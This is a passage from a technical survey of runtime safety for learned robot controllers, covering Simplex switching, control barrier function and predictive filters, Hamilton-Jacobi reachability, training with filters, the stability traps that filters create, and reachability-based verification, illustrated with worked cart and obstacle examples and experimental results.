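The estimate of the recoverable set was also wrong. It implied the robot would never stray more than 0.681 m, but with a deliberately under-trained network the robot reached 0.936 m. The simulations hadn't covered turns as sharp as those on the track. The robot stayed within the 1 m limit only because the limit left some margin.

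*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) aims to let the learned controller run in more states by using two backups. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one returns the robot to its path sooner. The learned controller may continue as long as either backup could recover, and the monitor can switch between backups during a recovery. The monitor also accounts for how sharply the path bends, since a robot can recover on a gentle curve from states it could not recover from on a tight one. The heavy computation is done in advance and takes about 100 minutes per backup. The recoverable sets are backed by a proof, whereas the earlier ones relied on a sample of simulations.

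The experimenters then injected faults by reversing the learned controller's steering. With the monitor looking one step (0.05 s) ahead, the robot stayed within 1 m in thousands of simulations that used the same equations as the proof. With the same monitor, the real robot strayed as far as 11.4 m. The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. With a lookahead of ten steps, the real robot stayed within the limit when either backup was used alone, but exceeded it three times in 43 interventions when both were available. These violations occurred when the monitor switched directly to the faster backup. Only a lookahead of 15 steps kept the robot within 1 m in every configuration.

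The experimenters found the 15 steps by trial, so the proof applies only to the idealised robot, and the evidence for the real robot's safety comes from testing. In a final trial, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot around an urban test track with a lookahead of 12 steps. The robot strayed no more than 0.41 m in three runs. At 95 per cent confidence, three runs without a failure do not rule out a failure rate above 60 per cent.

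### Shared computers and sensors

A backup on the same computer as the network may fail along with it. Neural networks usually run on large software libraries under a general-purpose operating system such as Linux, which can crash, respond late or be hacked. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a hypervisor, a small program that divides one chip into separate virtual machines. They ran the network in one machine and the monitor, the backup and the actuator code in the other. In their pendulum experiment, the monitor also checked whether the network's commands arrived on time.

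The experimenters tested a rover in a corridor, with speed limits that tightened as it approached an obstacle. They had set the limits by experiment because the floor was slippery. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 0.1 s. To imitate a cyber-attack, they doubled the speeds that the network commanded. With the limits in place, the rover still reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

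The pendulum, which a motor has to keep upright, left much less time. The full exchange between the two machines took up to 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. To save time, the monitor checked only whether the present state was recoverable and didn't predict the next one. The induction proof therefore doesn't apply, since one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the monitor detected it. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this gap but say it never caused trouble in their experiments, where their estimate of the recoverable set was much smaller than the true one.

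Running the learned controller and its backup on separate machines doesn't protect against errors from a sensor they share. The rover's network, backup and monitor all used the same laser scanner to measure distances. If the laser passed through a glass door, all three would treat the path as clear.

### Errors in the monitor's own code

In Black-Box Simplex, both controllers can be wrong as long as the monitor is right. The monitor is usually a much smaller program than the network, so it is well suited to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's language model Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked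 with Theorem, a formal methods company.

Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports proofs that are too long for anyone to read in full. People don't need to read them, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, even one a language model presents confidently, and the checker is a small program that people have verified, as Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing with automatically generated inputs had missed.

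Claude proved a narrow property. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries. Each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. The result holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

A monitor with a proof of this kind could still let the cart crash if its code contains a mistake. If a programmer typed 10 m instead of 12.05 m as the switching distance at 10 m/s, the program would run without errors and the cart could hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. To rule this out, engineers would have to prove that the code switches whenever the predicted state is unrecoverable. This seems feasible because, according to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression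 method, matches its published specification.

Even a proof that the code follows the switching rule would not show that each check finishes within 0.1 s or that the real processor matches its model. It would also assume that the distance sensor is accurate and that the brakes still deliver 5 m/s².

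## Correcting unsafe commands with a safety filter

A Simplex switch gives the plant either the learned controller's command or the backup's, so the cart's brakes come on fully or not at all. A safety filter can make smaller corrections. If the network commands acceleration where gentle braking would be enough, the filter brakes gently. Engineers mostly compute the correction with control barrier functions, predictive filters or Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

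### Control barrier functions

The cart stays recoverable if h = d − v²/10 never falls below zero. A filter that checks this only at h = 0 has to brake fully at the last moment. A control barrier function limits the command earlier. It lets h fall, but more slowly as h gets closer to zero:

h′ ≥ −αh

The engineer picks the positive number α. If the inequality always holds, h after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. For the approaching cart, h′ = −v − (v/5)u, so the condition becomes

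u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1)

When the cart is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, h is 2. With α = 1, the acceleration limit is −4 m/s², so the cart has to brake at 4 m/s² or more. With α = 5, the limit is 0, so the cart may coast but not accelerate.

A larger α gives the network more freedom but makes braking start later and less gradually. At 10 m/s, the filter starts to require braking 20 m from the wall if α = 1, but only 12 m from the wall if α = 5. A large α also leaves less room for delay. If α = 20 and the filter runs every 0.1 s, it still allows full acceleration when the cart is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. After 0.1 s of full acceleration, the cart is 10.975 m from the wall but needs 11.025 m to stop.

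A plant with several commands has many safe combinations, and the filter looks for the one closest to the network's command u_net. If the plant's law of motion is x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_net‖²
subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x), with u within the actuator limits

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u. Standard solvers solve small ones in under a millisecond. The solving time grows with the number of constraints, and in a team of robots every pair adds one. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured 0.3 ms for three robots and 16.9 ms for twenty, a third of the time between commands.

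The guarantee assumes that f, g and the state are known and that h is a valid barrier function. A valid h leaves at least one allowed command at every state where h ≥ 0. The cart's h meets this condition because its limit on u never drops below −5 while h ≥ 0, and the brakes can deliver −5.

If an engineer uses the distance as the safety function, h = d, its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain u. A common shortcut is to treat the speed as the command and limit it to αd. To stay at that limit as it approaches the wall, the cart has to brake at αv, which exceeds its maximum of 5 m/s² at any speed above 5/α. With α = 1, a cart 20 m away at 20 m/s satisfies the limit exactly, but it needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 14 m/s even under full braking.

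*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut on a simulated plant much like the cart. The learned controller earned more reward the further it went beyond the safe region, up to a point. When episodes started from recoverable states, the shortcut kept 99.95 per cent of them safe with α = 0.5 and none with α = 3. A barrier function that accounted for the acceleration limit kept every episode safe and earned more reward than the shortcut with α = 0.5. The 99.95 per cent figure depends on the plant's low speeds and isn't a guarantee. Above a certain speed, following the limit at α = 0.5 takes more braking than the plant has.

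If no allowed command satisfies the inequality, the quadratic program has no solution. For robots controlled through acceleration commands, Gadipudi and colleagues let the solver violate the inequality at a penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but that command may be unsafe.

### Predictive filters

Finding a valid h by hand is hard for most plants. A predictive filter avoids this by searching for a safe backup trajectory at every step. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, give the version for linear plants:

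minimise ‖u₀ − u_net‖² over the commands u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1)
subject to x_(k+1) = Ax_k + Bu_k, with every state safe, every command allowed, and x_N in the terminal set

The terminal set contains states where the plant can stay safe forever, such as the cart at rest in front of the wall. As in MPC, the filter applies only the first command and then solves the problem again. The proof uses the same induction as for Black-Box Simplex, but the filter chooses the plan itself, so it can look for the one that changes the network's command least.

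Suppose the predictive filter plans the cart's motion over 25 steps of 0.1 s. When the cart is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the filter lets the network accelerate at up to about 4.8 m/s² for one step, because full braking afterwards would still stop the cart in time. The barrier function with α = 1 required braking at 4 m/s² in the same state. The predictive filter gives the network more freedom, but it also postpones braking until the cart has to brake hard. The horizon must also be long enough for the cart to stop. Above 12.5 m/s the cart can't stop within 2.5 s, so the filter's optimization problem has no solution even a kilometre from the wall.

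Yin and colleagues counted about 1 million arithmetic operations per step for a plant like the cart and 2.6 million for a system of four connected water tanks. Nonlinear plants need a harder optimisation or an approximate model, and an approximate model can be dangerous. In one test, a cart had to balance a pole while following a moving target with very noisy commands, and the filter predicted the motion with linearised equations. The plant broke its limits on 68 per cent of steps with the filter and 23 per cent without it.

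With still more noise, the filter's optimisation problem had no solution. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the short horizon, but once a predictive filter with an exact model and a proper terminal set has found one solution, it will always have another, however short its horizon. The filter also failed on the cart-like plant, whose equations it knew exactly, so the linearised model can't fully explain the failures.

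### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The third method computes the largest possible recoverable set, so the designer doesn't have to guess a barrier function or a terminal set. Let ℓ(x) be the current safety margin, which for the cart is the distance d. Let V(x) be the smallest margin the plant will ever reach from state x under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. The plant is recoverable exactly where V ≥ 0. For the approaching cart without disturbances, V is d − v²/10, the same function as h.

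Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, write V as the solution of

∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) = 0, starting from V = ℓ

where w is the disturbance. A computer solves this backwards in time on a grid of states. It starts with the present margin at every grid point and lowers V wherever a smaller margin is unavoidable one time step later. It repeats this until it has covered the chosen horizon, and the states with negative V are those from which the plant can't avoid failure within that time.

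The usual approach, described in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), is for the filter to intervene only when V is close to zero. If it always applied the command that keeps V as high as possible, the cart could never approach the wall. Engineers can also use V as the barrier function in a quadratic program.

The drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 values for the cart and a trillion for a plant with six state variables. A humanoid with 29 joints has at least 58 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would have at least 10¹¹⁶ values. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six variables and says that even small problems take seconds to minutes to solve.

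That timing is out of date for the smallest problems. On one workstation graphics card, Weekly and Bayen solved a pursuit problem with three variables in 9 ms and one with four variables, at 31 points each, in 16 ms. A robot could therefore recompute its recoverable set while moving, for instance after finding that the floor is wet. But each additional variable multiplies the number of grid points by 31, so six variables at the same resolution would take at least 15 seconds. The computed set is also approximate, so a careful filter has to leave a margin for the grid's error.

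### Filters learned from data

For larger plants, researchers train a neural network to approximate V. The FAITH filter of Zhang and colleagues does this by reinforcement learning, without a model of the plant. One network, the safety critic, learns a function Q that satisfies

Q(x, u) = max{harm(x), min over u′ of Q(x_next, u′)}

Harm is positive when the plant is in an unsafe state. Q is the worst harm that will ever occur if the plant applies command u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards, so a command is acceptable if Q ≤ 0. A second network learns to make the smallest correction that gives an acceptable command. If no command is acceptable, it learns to minimize Q instead.

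Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated 29-joint humanoid that had to keep every part of its body out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. With FAITH, the walking robot stayed out in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.37 per cent without a filter, and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered reward. When something pushed the robot, it stayed out in 85.45 per cent of runs with FAITH and 21.53 per cent without a filter. After a hard push, the filtered robot let itself fall away from the person.

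A much simpler filter, which applied the speed-limit shortcut to the robot's walking command, did almost as well. It reached 99.71 per cent in the walking test, with the same reward as FAITH, and up to 84.52 per cent in the pushing test. A gap of one percentage point in the pushing test could be due to chance.

These rates are measured, and Zhang and colleagues say that learning errors leave FAITH without a formal guarantee. The rates can depend heavily on training settings. On the cart-like plant, FAITH kept every episode safe, but when Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum weight on safety in training to a quarter, only 0.01 per cent of episodes were safe.

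Yin and colleagues wanted a learned filter that people could still verify. They kept the quadratic program of a predictive filter but used reinforcement learning to set the numbers in its constraints. On the plant like the cart, the learned filter needed 21,200 operations per step, about a fiftieth as many as the original, and it had no violations in any test. An ordinary neural network trained for the same job left up to 17.67 per cent of steps unsafe.

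The filter provably keeps a linear plant safe for every possible command from the learned controller if a certain optimisation problem has a non-negative minimum. Solving that problem requires the plant's equations, so a filter that learns without a model still needs one to be certified. The proof also assumes that the filter's solver runs until it converges, whereas a fast filter stops after a few iterations. The experiments measure violation rates and do not provide certificates.

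Some hazards, such as spilling the contents of an open bag while lifting it, are hard to express in terms of positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead applies reachability to a compressed description of camera images that a network learns. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter of this kind prevented spills but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. Because the training had labelled each state only as safe or unsafe, the filter couldn't rank two safe commands by risk until a spill was imminent. The remedy is a safety margin that changes smoothly.

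### Filtering robots that imitate demonstrations

Many robot arms now run diffusion policies, networks that generate a short sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise. Like most vision-language-action models, these policies learn from human demonstrations. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work that applied barrier-function filters to the outputs of vision-language-action models without changing the models.

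A correction can cause problems by moving the robot somewhere no demonstration went. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called PACS that changes the robot's speed but not its path. PACS turns the network's movements into a trajectory and adds a stop along the same path. Up to 1,000 times a second, it computes everywhere the robot and a nearby person could be before the robot stops. If the two regions overlap, the robot follows the last stopping motion that passed the check. The network receives camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so slowing down doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs.

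In simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the arm succeeded in 69 per cent of attempts with PACS and 4 per cent with a barrier function that pushed the arm out of the way. When a real arm sorted blocks beside a person, it succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with PACS and 43 per cent with the barrier function. PACS also took less time to compute, at 0.20 ms per step compared with 0.64 ms for the barrier function.

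Across all the real tasks, the unfiltered robot violated its safety rules 56 per cent of the time. Römer and colleagues measured no violations with PACS, and task success stayed about the same. The proof matters more here than the test, because 120 runs without a violation would by themselves be compatible with a failure rate of 2.5 per cent per run. The proof assumes known limits on how fast the person can move, on sensor errors and delays, and on how far the arm strays from its trajectory. For close collaboration, "safe" can include contact below an energy limit.

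PACS works well when the obstacle is a person, because people usually move on. If the obstacle stays where it is, stopping on the path leaves the task unfinished. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that choosing the safe command closest to the original can hold a robot at an obstacle's edge indefinitely, which is part of the wider question of how filters affect stability. Its method keeps the barrier constraint and adds a preference for commands that lead around the obstacle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) instead changes the training data, collecting more varied demonstrations so that the model can continue from wherever a filter leaves it.

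### Training with the filter on

Mistakes during reinforcement learning can be expensive on a real machine, but a safety filter can catch them. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, trained a filter inside a learned model of the plant. The filter avoided failures and states where the model's predictions were uncertain, and the permitted region grew as new data made the model more reliable.

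In simulations of a pole-balancing cart and a two-legged walker, this method reduced failures during training at least 100-fold compared with three other methods. The cart failed at most once per training run. These counts exclude any failures during an initial round of data collection. A method without safety measures still learned to perform better than this one.

Theory also supports training with a filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which keeps the plant recoverable and changes only commands that would make it unrecoverable.

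Ablation experiments, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributed, support this. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy through the FAITH filter and another without it, then ran both with the filter on. In a driving test, the policy trained through the filter earned an average reward of 19.20 and was safe in every episode, while the other earned 8.96 and was safe in 98.44 per cent of episodes.

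*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a similar result for a pole-balancing cart, where removing the filter and its penalty roughly doubled one measure of deviation from the target. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an agent controlling a drifting car learned faster with a filter, and the filter's corrections became smaller as training went on.

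The objection is that the network may come to rely on the filter's corrections. When the cart is at 12 m and 10 m/s with α = 1, the filter changes light braking, coasting and full acceleration all to braking at 4 m/s². The three commands have the same outcome, so training doesn't teach the network to choose the safest. The filter also keeps the cart away from near-collisions, so the network gets little experience of them.

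Gadipudi and colleagues measured how much this matters by training simulated robots to cross an arena with a filter on and then removing it. Their remedy, distillation, generates synthetic states just before a collision and trains the network to copy the filter's commands in those states. They combined it with the learning algorithms soft actor-critic, which evaluates the commands that the network proposes, and implicit Q-learning, which learns only from the commands that the robots carried out. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision after training with three robots.

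| Training method | Three robots | Sixteen robots |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3 | 100 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0 | 100 |
| Soft actor-critic with distillation | 0 | 13 |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0 | 7 |
| Distillation only | 0 | 2 |

In a broader experiment, reported in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with different filters, penalties and learning algorithms, and tested each with the filter on and off. They too found that agents could become dependent on the filter, and they conclude that training with one always carries this risk. Simplex-style switching to a backup helped learning most. Almost all the advantages of earlier safe-learning methods they tried to replicate disappeared under fair comparison, so favourable results from a single laboratory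 deserve some caution.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the filter stays on after training. Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of training through a filter with the filter still running, while the 98.3 per cent figure was measured on robots whose filter had been removed. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter on throughout, so that the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it. The evidence favours training with the filter if it will stay on, but a network that will run without it also has to learn from its unsafe commands. The results for the pendulum networks in the Neural Simplex experiments support the same conclusion.

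*CBF-RL* (2025) trains an agent with a safety filter and rewards it for avoiding the filter's corrections, then runs it without the filter. In tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, this worked well for one robot but led to collisions in up to 44 per cent of episodes with three robots that sensed only their surroundings. Their method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes under the same conditions. In 17 of 18 flights with small real drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

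They also prove a bound for robots that command their speed directly. If the network never violates the barrier condition by more than ν, h never falls below −ν/α. With α = 2, for example, a violation of up to 0.1 m/s takes the robot at most 5 cm past its margin. The bound doesn't determine how large ν will be in states that training didn't cover. For robots that command acceleration, like the drones and the cart, the corresponding bound was too loose to be useful, so the evidence for their safety is their test results.

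A learned controller's dependence on its filter can matter even when the filter stays on, because the filter's sensors or model may fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise using a filter to add to confidence in the learned controller, not to replace that confidence. There is no basis for such confidence in a network that collides in 98 per cent of episodes without its filter.

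## How a safety filter can destroy stability

A filter that keeps the plant safe can also stop it from ever reaching its target, though the cart happens to avoid this problem. With weak damping (c = 0.2), the parking rule drove the cart into the wall. A barrier-function filter prevents the crash, and the cart still parks because the filter only adds braking while the cart is moving towards the wall, which makes the energy V = ½v² + ½e² fall faster.

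But the cart's wall is beyond its parking spot. When an obstacle stands between the plant and its target, the filter can cancel the controller's push toward the target, and the plant then stops before reaching the target.

### Where the plant gets stuck

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, worked out where this happens. They start with a nominal controller k, meaning the controller whose commands the filter corrects, and assume that k alone would bring the plant to its target from every state. With the filter added, the plant can also rest at a point x\* exactly when

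h(x\*) = 0 and f̃(x\*) = δ g(x\*) G⁻¹ g(x\*)ᵀ ∇h(x\*) for some δ < 0

The terms are:

- f̃(x) = f(x) + g(x)k(x) is the plant's motion without the filter.
- ∇h is the direction in which the barrier function rises fastest. At the edge of an obstacle, it points straight out of the obstacle.
- g converts commands into motion, so gᵀ∇h measures how strongly each command raises h.
- G sets the cost of correcting each command. The filter minimises (u − k)ᵀG(u − k), which is the ordinary squared distance if G is the identity matrix.
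- δ is a negative number, so the unfiltered motion points against the barrier.

The product gG⁻¹gᵀ∇h is the direction in which the filter pushes the plant, because this raises h with the smallest weighted correction. The equation therefore describes states where the nominal controller pushes in exactly the opposite direction. If the control input is a robot's velocity and the filter weights corrections equally in all directions, these are the points where the nominal controller steers the robot into the obstacle at a right angle to its surface.

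These points are on the boundary of the safe set because the filter corrects a command no more than necessary. Whenever it makes a correction, h′ = −αh, so a plant at rest, which has h′ = 0, must also have h = 0. Where the filter makes no correction, the plant follows the nominal controller and rests only at the target.

### One obstacle and two controllers

Suppose a robot moves in the plane with x′ = u. Its target is the origin, and a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (0, 3), so h = x₁² + (x₂ − 3)² − 1. Compare two nominal controllers:

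- the even controller, u = −x
- the uneven controller, u = −(5x₁, x₂), which corrects sideways errors five times as strongly

Without an obstacle, both controllers bring the robot to the origin from any starting point. At (0, 4), the top of the obstacle, both command the velocity (0, −4). The gradient of h there is (0, 2), so the equation holds with δ = −2. The filtered robot therefore stays at that point under either controller.

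What differs is what happens nearby. Let φ be the robot's angle around the obstacle, measured from the top, so that its position on the circle is (sin φ, 3 + cos φ). On the circle, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle and leaves the part along the circle. That part is the commanded velocity's component in the direction (cos φ, −sin φ). For the even controller,

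φ′ = −sin φ cos φ + (3 + cos φ) sin φ = 3 sin φ

Near the top, φ′ is about 3φ, so any small deviation grows, and the robot slides round the obstacle and continues to the target. The top is a saddle, a resting point that attracts the robot from one direction (here, straight above) and repels it in another. Only a perfectly aligned robot gets stuck. If the gains are per second, a robot that lands 0.001 radians off takes about 2.3 seconds to slide one radian round the obstacle.

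For the uneven controller,

φ′ = −5 sin φ cos φ + (3 + cos φ) sin φ = (3 − 4 cos φ) sin φ

Near the top, this is approximately −φ, so deviations shrink. A robot on the circle within 41.4° of the top slides back to the top and stays there. If the robot is off the circle, the filter's rule h′ = −αh draws it towards the circle, so the top attracts the robot from all nearby positions.

Robots that had a clear path can also end up in the trap. Starting from (4, 8), a robot under the even controller follows a straight line that misses the obstacle by 0.34. The uneven controller removes the sideways error first. If α is large, so that the filter acts only near the obstacle, the robot comes down onto the obstacle about 7° from its top and gets stuck.

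Choosing another barrier function for the same obstacle doesn't change the number or location of the unwanted resting points, as *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) proves. At the boundary, the gradients of any two suitable barrier functions differ only in length. For example, multiplying h by x₁² + x₂² + 1 makes the gradient at (0, 4) 17 times as long and δ 17 times smaller, but the robot rests in the same place. Whether a resting point attracts nearby trajectories also stays the same if the two functions' second derivatives are related in a certain way.

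Changing α doesn't help either. According to *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024), α affects how fast the plant approaches the boundary near such a point, but not whether the plant then slides away.

### How many traps there are

For a plant with two state variables and a single bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues (2025) assume that every unwanted resting point is either a saddle or attracting. They show that saddles outnumber attracting points by one, so the total is odd. The even controller has one such point, a saddle. The uneven controller has three, the trap at the top and a saddle 41.4° to either side of it. If the safe set is itself bounded and in one piece, half the points are saddles.

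A bounded safe set may contain no unwanted equilibria, but a bounded obstacle always creates at least one. Koditschek showed in 1987 that no continuous controller can bring the plant safely round a bounded obstacle to its target from every start. Roughly, some starts lead round the left and others round the right, and from somewhere between them the plant can do neither. The best possible outcome is therefore a single unwanted equilibrium that is a saddle. For linear plants in the plane with a round obstacle, almost every start then leads to the target if α is large enough.

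A safety filter can trap the plant even when no obstacle lies between it and the target. In one example from the 2025 paper, the safe set is a disc that contains the target, so a straight path to the target is always safe. But the nominal controller steers the plant outwards before bringing it back, and the filtered plant gets stuck on the edge of the disc.

In another example, a linear plant with only one command must avoid a U-shaped obstacle whose open side faces away from the target. A point on the inside of the U attracts the plant under every linear controller that would stabilise it without the obstacle. The argument doesn't rule out a nonlinear controller that lets the plant escape.

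### Motion that never settles

A filtered plant can also keep moving forever. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose filter limits sideslip, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels. The model has two state variables, sideslip and yaw rate (how fast the car turns), and the car is stable at every speed without the filter.

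Turning the wheel to reduce sideslip works at once, but it also builds up a yaw rate that increases sideslip again, so the filter has to steer more. Above 12.9 m/s, the delayed increase is larger than the immediate reduction. At 10 m/s, the filtered car returned to straight driving from every starting state. At 30 m/s, with a sideslip limit of 2° and α = 2, a car starting with no sideslip recovered only if its initial yaw rate was between −5° and 29° per second. Outside that range, the sideslip stayed within its limit, but the filter steered harder and harder and the yaw rate grew without bound. The model doesn't limit the steering angle, but a real car's steering would reach its stop, and the filter could then no longer guarantee the sideslip limit either.

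Sometimes no choice of filter can prevent such runaway motion. For any linear plant with fewer commands than state variables, Mestres and colleagues (2025) construct a safe set for which every controller that keeps the plant safe drives it to infinity from some starting states. If the obstacle is bounded, however, then for any chosen bounded region of starting states, a large enough α keeps the motion bounded.

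Limit cycles, in which the plant repeats the same loop forever, are also possible. A large enough α rules them out in the plane, but not in three dimensions. In an example from the same paper, a plant can circle forever on the surface of a ball, on the side away from the target, for any barrier function and any α. With the paper's numbers, the motion along the surface is φ′ = (2 − 5 cos φ) sin φ, where φ is the angle from the ball's farthest point. The loop is at cos φ = 0.4 and repels nearby trajectories. A plant slightly outside it gets away, while one slightly inside slides to the farthest point and gets stuck, which matters more in practice than the loop itself.

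Kiss and colleagues found a loop that does attract trajectories. Their plant has three state variables and one flat constraint, meaning a limit on a weighted sum of the state variables. The motion is stable if the filter is always on or always off, but alternating between the two sustains an oscillation. Every trajectory they computed from a starting point outside a narrow region around the target ended in this loop.

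### Remedies and what they cost

Adding a Lyapunov condition to the filter's quadratic program to restore stability can leave the program with no solution. The condition requires the command to reduce an energy function V. For the robot at (0, 4) with V = ½(x₁² + x₂²), V′ = 4u₂, so the Lyapunov condition requires u₂ < 0. The barrier condition requires 2u₂ ≥ 0, so no command satisfies both.

One of the conditions must therefore be relaxed, and if safety comes first, it is the Lyapunov condition. Mestres and colleagues (2025) point out that filters with Lyapunov terms can create unwanted resting points in the interior of the safe set, whereas an ordinary barrier-function filter creates them only on the boundary. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026) report in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* that the designers of one such filter with Lyapunov terms proved convergence only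 from starting points near the target.

The conflict disappears if the safe set consists of all states where V is below some level. The nominal controller keeps the state inside such a set, so the filter never has to act. For the robot, the largest such set that avoids the obstacle is a disc of radius 2 around the target. The guarantee then no longer covers starting points outside this disc, including all those behind the obstacle.

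Retuning the nominal controller can work better. Swapping the robot's two gains, so that u = −(x₁, 5x₂), changes the motion along the circle to φ′ = (15 + 4 cos φ) sin φ and turns the trap at the top into a saddle. Without the obstacle, both versions converge at the same two rates, so those rates can't be used to tell which one gets stuck. The retuned controller suits only this layout, though, because an obstacle centred at (3, 0) would trap it just as the original obstacle trapped the uneven controller.

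*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. Its algorithm simulates the filtered plant from many starts and adjusts α, G and the nominal gains together, while keeping the nominal controller stable at every step. In a simulated workspace with five elliptical obstacles, the initial design had three attracting traps. After training, only unstable resting points remained, and every sampled start led to the target. The evidence comes from simulations of robots whose control input is their velocity in the plane, like the one above.

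For linear plants with a flat constraint, Mestres and colleagues (2026) give a way to prove stability instead. They look for a nominal gain for which a single energy function decreases whether or not the filter is correcting. If such a gain exists, using it guarantees that the plant reaches its target from every starting state. But if the plant has only one command, as the car does, changing the nominal gain, α or G cannot remove the kind of runaway motion described above, and can only change which starting states lead to it.

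The remaining option is to let a planner choose a route around the obstacle. A waypoint at (2, 4) frees the robot from the top of the obstacle, and both original controllers reach the origin from there. This doesn't contradict Koditschek's result, because the planner stores its choice of the right-hand side, so the robot's command no longer depends on its position alone. The planner needs a map of the obstacle and must keep its choice fixed. If it chose again at every step, the robot could switch back and forth between left and right.

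### Learned controllers

Most of the reassuring results above assume a nominal controller that stabilises the plant and is smooth enough that a small change of state causes a proportionately small change of command. Analysing whether a resting point attracts also requires the controller to have derivatives. The results for the car, the retuning algorithm and the energy-function test also assume that the nominal controller is linear. A neural network usually isn't linear, and there may be no proof that it stabilises the plant, although such proofs are possible for some networks. A policy that chooses its actions at random or remembers past observations doesn't define a single motion for each state, so the theorems don't apply to it directly.

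For any network whose command depends continuously on the state, the equation for the resting points still gives the points where the filter holds the plant in place. But it no longer gives all the resting points, because the network may also stop the plant in open space. The counts and the guarantee that almost every starting state leads to the target can fail for the same reason.

The impossibility results also apply in full to neural network controllers. Koditschek's result holds for any continuous network, however long it is trained. In the safe sets constructed by Mestres and colleagues (2025), the system diverges for some initial states under any smooth network that keeps it safe, as it does under any other such controller.

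Engineers can still use the equation to look for traps before deployment. For a robot that commands its own velocity, they would scan the edges of known obstacles for points where the network steers straight into the obstacle, then simulate the robot from nearby positions to see whether it slides away. Randomness in the policy would soon push the robot off a saddle, but the filtered robot would slide back to an attracting trap after a small disturbance.

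## Proving that a neural controller stays safe for a set time

A simulation follows the plant from one starting state, so even a million simulations leave some starting states untested. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of starting states at once. Hamilton-Jacobi methods compute the best possible command in every state, whereas the analysis described here takes a trained network without changing it and computes where the plant could go within a fixed time.

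The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method is always fast. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a simpler set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the plant stays safe for the set time.

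### The steps of the calculation

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple set, such as a box.
2. Bound the commands that the network can output for the states in that set.
3. Use the plant's equations to enclose every state that the plant can reach before the network's next command.
4. If this enclosure touches an unsafe state, stop without a proof. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the states at the next command, until the time is up.

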